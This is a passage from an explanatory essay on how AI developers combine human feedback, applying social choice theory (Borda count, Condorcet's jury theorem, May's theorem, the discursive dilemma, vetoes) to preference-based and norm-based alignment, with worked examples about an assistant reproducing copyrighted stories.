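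The 40% of the first group who didn't switch may have had a second reason. Someone who objects to copying both because the author hasn't agreed and because it is illegal to sell copies without the publisher's permission will still object after losing the first reason. Her answer doesn't show that she invented the first reason. The researchers could also remove the second, although each new piece of information makes it easier for participants to guess which answer the researchers hope to hear.

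Researchers can't remove every reason, either. Most people who say that an assistant may not help poison a neighbour would give the harm to the neighbour as their reason. If researchers stipulate that the substance is harmless, they are no longer asking about poisoning. They can vary the details here, for instance by asking about a poison that causes a day's illness instead of death, but they have to rely mostly on what people say.

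## Whether norm answers should be combined differently

Developers usually ask many people, then have to combine the answers into a single instruction for the assistant. Dana's "no" and Paul's "no" look the same on the form, but a developer might have good reason to combine answers like hers differently from answers like his.

On this proposal, a preference counts toward the total as a claim. Paul wants original stories, and his wish counts because the assistant serves him too, whether or not anyone else thinks it sensible. Dana's report of the current rule is evidence about a standard, so it should count for more if she knows the rule well and for nothing if she is guessing. When people are still settling a standard, an answer can instead state the terms the respondent would accept.

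### Interests and judgements

Sen drew a similar distinction in another 1977 paper, *Social Choice Theory: A Re-examination*. Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual votes, rankings or judgements into collective decisions. Sen complained that economists used the same general framework for combining people's interests and for combining their judgements. That framework, which Kenneth Arrow introduced in 1951, works only with rankings, and Sen thought it inadequate for interests.

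Suppose three people vote on how to divide a cake, and two of them win by majority with a plan to split it between themselves. Each vote correctly reflects the voter's interest, but the votes don't show how much each person gains or loses, for instance that the third person hasn't eaten since yesterday. If they were instead trying to remember how many eggs the recipe needs, hunger would be irrelevant, and they should listen to whoever has baked the cake before.

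There is an old argument for combining judgements by majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the jury theorem that Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one juror, and approaches certainty of being right as the jury grows. With eleven jurors, the majority is right 92% of the time if each juror is right 70% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

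The theorem applies to question B if people are reporting a rule. In that case, a developer has a reason to ask more people, but doing so will make the result worse if most of them misunderstand the rule. The theorem does not apply to question A, because the two of the original ten respondents who said they wouldn't enjoy the stories were not mistaken, even though the other eight said they would.

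### What standard training does with disagreement

Most developers put everybody's comparisons into one dataset and fit one reward model to it, without choosing how to combine the answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when there is "hidden context", the fitted scores rank outputs by a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which question she was answering.

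An output's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. With *m* outputs, one can write it as

$$B(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Suppose ten annotators compare three outputs: a reproduction of a story, a summary of it and a refusal. Six like the reproduction best, then the summary, then the refusal. The other four like the summary best, then the refusal, then the reproduction.

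| Output | Against the reproduction | Against the summary | Against the refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | – | Wins 6 of 10 | Wins 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Summary | Wins 4 of 10 | – | Wins 10 of 10 | 70% |
| Refusal | Wins 4 of 10 | Wins 0 of 10 | – | 20% |

The summary ranks first, although six of the ten annotators prefer the reproduction. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these 30 comparisons gives the summary a score about 0.3 points higher than the reproduction's. That difference corresponds to a predicted win rate of 58% for the summary against the reproduction, compared with the actual 40%.

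If the developer had never included the refusal, the reproduction would have come first, by 60% to 40%. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same weakness. Even with unlimited data, its ranking depends on which alternatives the developer sampled. They also found the effect in a real poll that asked 5,101 Americans whether they would consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put "not too likely" first, though it was the second or third choice of each political group. A modest change in how often each alternative appeared put a different answer first.

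The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes several further complications. One is that near-copies can change the ranking. If the language model in the example had produced four almost identical reproductions instead of one, and annotators were split evenly between them, each reproduction would have a Borda count of 54%, ahead of the summary's 52%. Another is that developers often simplify the data by recording only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the model. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many of these contests they win. In the original example, the reproduction wins both of its contests by six to four, so it comes first. The same opinions from the same ten people can therefore produce a model that favours reproducing stories or one that favours summarising them.

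The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited data and a separate score for every output. Real reward models have to generalise, so changing one output's score changes others too. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make a model rank one output above another that every annotator preferred.

### What the Borda count leaves out

The Borda count can still be useful. It favours outputs that most people find acceptable, which is often what a group wants when choosing a restaurant. But it combines interests poorly when the stakes are unequal. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it takes 1 point of benefit from each of eight users and gives 20 to each of the other two.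 The information adds an average of 3.2 points per user, but it wins only 20% of comparisons, so the model learns to leave it out.

Pooled comparisons can't reveal this loss, because the record would be the same if the two students gained 1 point instead of 20. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method using only anonymous comparisons can reliably recover the ranking by average benefit. Developers can do better if they keep track of which answers came from the same person. This supports Sen's complaint about interests, since the comparisons leave out how much people gain or lose.

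For norms, the more serious danger is mixing standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on the full dataset. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a language model into giving a harmful response.

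| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model puts judgements of harm and helpfulness on a single scale, where they count against each other. But one annotator can call a bomb recipe helpful and another can call it harmful without disagreeing, and they may both be right. A developer who keeps the two sets of judgements separate can decide that no amount of helpfulness makes up for serious harm.

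Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial remedy for datasets in which nobody recorded the question. Their method gives each output a range of scores, so a developer can judge the output by the low end of its range. In one version, this cut the rate for the combined data from 32.1% to 13.4% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. The range is wide both when annotators applied different standards and when they had different tastes, so a developer can't tell from its width which happened.

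### Ten answers and three rules

A developer who deliberately pools answers still has to pick a rule for combining them. Suppose ten new respondents, all from an online readers' forum, answer question B. Seven say an assistant may reproduce copyrighted stories, and three say it may not. One of the three is Vera, a novelist who owns the copyright in her stories.

| Pooling rule | Effect on the ten answers | Verdict |
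|---|---|---|
| Majority | Seven outnumber three | The assistant may reproduce the stories |
| 80% agreement, either way | Neither side has eight | None |
| Veto for copyright holders | Vera's "no" is decisive | The assistant may not reproduce Vera's stories |

The verdict changes with the rule, even though the answers stay the same. The developer could also give extra weight to people directly affected by copying. If Vera's answer counted six times, "no" would win eight to seven.

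Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only way to decide between two options that meets four conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It works for every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes in the votes, so that one person switching sides always breaks a tie. The veto doesn't treat all voters alike. The 80% rule fails the last condition, because moving from five votes each to six against four still produces no verdict. If the developer makes refusal the default whenever the forum falls short of 80%, the rule no longer treats the options alike. Criminal courts accept a similar imbalance when they presume that a defendant is innocent.

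A threshold makes sense for norms because, on Bicchieri's definition, a social norm exists only if enough people are prepared to follow it. A split of seven to three may therefore be evidence that the forum has no shared norm about copying, while a similar split over who would enjoy the stories would just mean that tastes differ. But groups use thresholds for wishes too. A tennis club might require 80% of its members to agree before it sells a court, whatever their reasons.

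### Vetoes and extra weight

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto, instead of following a majority that would enjoy copied stories. They offer two justifications. The first comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that people should live by principles nobody could reasonably reject. On this view, respecting authors as persons involves taking seriously their claims to own their work. The second is that everyone would prefer a policy of vetoes if they reflected on it and understood its costs and benefits.

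The second justification helps norm-based alignment less than the first because it bases the veto on preferences, though reflective ones. Someone who defends the measurement objection could accept the veto for that reason.

For judgements about harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose choosing annotators from the people the harm would affect most or, when disagreement is serious, giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. They worry that the majority may not notice certain kinds of harm. If most annotators miss an antisemitic trope, a model that follows the majority will miss it too. These annotators are right less than half the time, so by the jury theorem, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

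Giving extra weight to people who suffer a harm can improve the evidence, because they usually know more about it. It can also be fairer, because they have more to lose. These two reasons can lead to different weights. Vera probably knows better than most readers what copying does to a novelist's income, so her answers about harm are good evidence, but she may know no more than they do about what copyright law permits. A developer who wanted to know the law should give extra weight to a copyright lawyer, even one who had never written a story.

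Extra weight and vetoes also make sense for preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves give the example of someone who finds a mask inconvenient and someone else who will fall severely ill if the first person doesn't wear one. The wish to avoid illness should count for more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such protection into a preference-based method, by maximising people's total welfare subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose. Suppose letting the assistant reproduce Vera's stories would give each of the nine other forum members 1 point of welfare and take 6 from her. Total welfare would rise by 3, but a limit of 5 on any one person's loss would rule it out. The result here is the same as with a veto, although the method uses only preferences.

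A veto fits norm answers especially well when people are negotiating a standard, because each of them can refuse terms that treat her unfairly. But ten separate answers to question B don't give enough information for this, because what someone will accept depends on what else is on offer. Vera might agree, for example, if the assistant's developer paid her for each copy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that actual negotiation is slow and suggest that AI systems could sometimes follow the terms people *would* agree to. A tally of "yes" and "no" answers doesn't supply those terms, so someone would have to work them out.

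### Three judges and a linked question

Judgements raise a separate difficulty when one answer follows from others. Suppose three judges must decide whether an assistant broke a rule against copying. The assistant broke the rule if and only if the story was still in copyright and the output copied a substantial part of it.

| | Was the story in copyright? | Did the output copy a substantial part? | Did the assistant break the rule? |
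|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the rule correctly to their own beliefs. But the majority is inconsistent, because it holds that the story was in copyright, that the output copied a substantial part and that the assistant didn't break the rule. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a version in 1986, in which a court decides a breach of contract case.

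The judges can settle the first two questions by majority and work out the third from those answers, in which case the assistant broke the rule. Or they can vote only on the third, in which case it didn't. A developer faces the same choice when training a model. Pooled verdicts would teach it to let this output pass, while pooled answers to the first two questions would teach it to object.

The second method makes the reasons public and keeps them consistent with the verdict. It also convicts the assistant when two of the three judges think it innocent. Which method is more accurate depends on how reliable the judges are on each question. Question A doesn't require this choice, because "I would enjoy it" doesn't have to follow from anything else the respondent said.

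### Preferences rewritten as judgements

Preferences can still produce the same pattern. Suppose three readers rank the outputs from the earlier example from best to worst. The first reader's order is reproduction, summary, refusal. The second's is summary, refusal, reproduction, and the third's is refusal, reproduction, summary. Each ranking can be rewritten as answers to three questions about which of two outputs is preferable.

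| | Is the reproduction preferable to the summary? | Is the summary preferable to the refusal? | Is the reproduction preferable to the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reader 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reader 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every entry matches the judges' table. The majority's answers form a cycle, a problem Condorcet discovered. The rule against copying links the judges' three questions, while the requirement that rankings be transitive links the readers' questions, so anyone who ranks the reproduction above the summary and the summary above the refusal must rank the reproduction above the refusal.

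In 2007, Dietrich and List used this translation to show that combining preferences can be represented as a special case of combining judgements. This let them derive Arrow's impossibility theorem from a more general result about judgements. The theorem is that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions.

Another of their results, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits to Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe, is that majorities can contradict themselves only if the questions allow three or more answers that are inconsistent together but become consistent when any one is removed. The majority's answers in both tables form such a set. Question B on its own doesn't allow one, so voting on it can't produce an inconsistency.

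The translation represents preferences as judgements, so the measurement objection also applies in reverse. If representing one thing as another were enough to reduce the first to the second, preference-based alignment would be judgement-based alignment.

That argument would be just as bad, because "the reproduction is preferable" can mean better by some shared standard or only better for the speaker. If the three readers mean the first, they disagree, and at least one of them is wrong. If each means "better for me", all three can be right, and the majority's "yes" doesn't answer any question that all of them were asked. The mathematics is the same either way, so it can't show which interpretation is correct.

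### Is the difference only in the analyst's use?

The main objection to distinguishing norms from preferences by how answers are pooled is that the analyst does the pooling. The forum's ten answers were the same under all three rules, and a developer could apply any of those rules to ten answers about enjoyment. If norms and preferences differ only in pooling, the difference may be in what developers do with the data and not in the data.

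One reply is that the right way to combine answers depends on what they are evidence of. Suppose a technician has readings of −20, −18 and −4 °C. If they come from three thermometers in one freezer, she should suspect the third thermometer, but if each comes from a different freezer, she should suspect that the third freezer is failing. She can calculate the median either way, but only the first case has a single temperature for it to estimate. Someone who confused the two cases would be wrong about the freezers, not just using the numbers differently.

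A method that is fair to people with competing wishes can discard most of what a group of witnesses knows. Wojtowicz and colleagues discuss random dictatorship, in which the developer picks one participant by lot and follows that person's preferences. This has an advantage for combining claims, because nobody can gain by misstating what she wants. But it is a poor way to combine evidence. If eleven jurors are each independently right 70% of the time, following one at random gives the right verdict 70% of the time, while following the majority gives it 92% of the time.

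This reply succeeds, but it makes pooling less useful as a test. The developer has to know what the answers are evidence of before choosing a rule for combining them, so she can't use the choice of rule to find out. If she mistakes ten wishes for ten reports and takes the majority, she will get a verdict with no sign of the mistake. Thresholds, vetoes and extra weight don't distinguish norms from preferences either, since each can be used for both.

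An answer can also be both a claim and evidence. Suppose a developer asks 500 people whether they would enjoy copied stories, to estimate how many of her two million users would. She is treating their preferences as evidence about all her users, but she may still think each user's enjoyment matters for its own sake.

The pooling method can change people's answers, though, if they know it in advance. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives annotators an incentive to misreport. In the earlier example, the six who like the reproduction best could pretend to rank the refusal above the summary. The summary's Borda count would fall from 70% to 40%, and the reproduction would win with 60%. Someone who only wanted to describe a rule accurately would have no motive to do this. A developer could therefore announce different pooling methods to different groups and treat any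 difference in their answers as some evidence that people were trying to influence the result. That evidence would be limited, because people who want to report a rule honestly may also care how the vote turns out.

### Constitutions that come from votes

Some developers avoid pooling thousands of separate verdicts by writing a constitution and training a model to follow it. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the problem "one level up", even though training a model to follow a written standard looks like a pure form of norm-based alignment. A constitution can itself come from combining people's preferences over principles, and somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

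If the readers' forum voted on a constitution for its assistant, the seven who accept copying might adopt the principle "Reproduce any story a reader asks for". Some might vote for it because they think it is fair, and others because they want free stories. If authors had a veto, the forum would adopt a different principle. So the defender of the measurement objection is right at least that the standard would depend on people's preferences and on the rule for combining them.

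But once the forum has adopted a principle, members can report what the principle requires whether or not they voted for it, as the housemates could with their rule about music.
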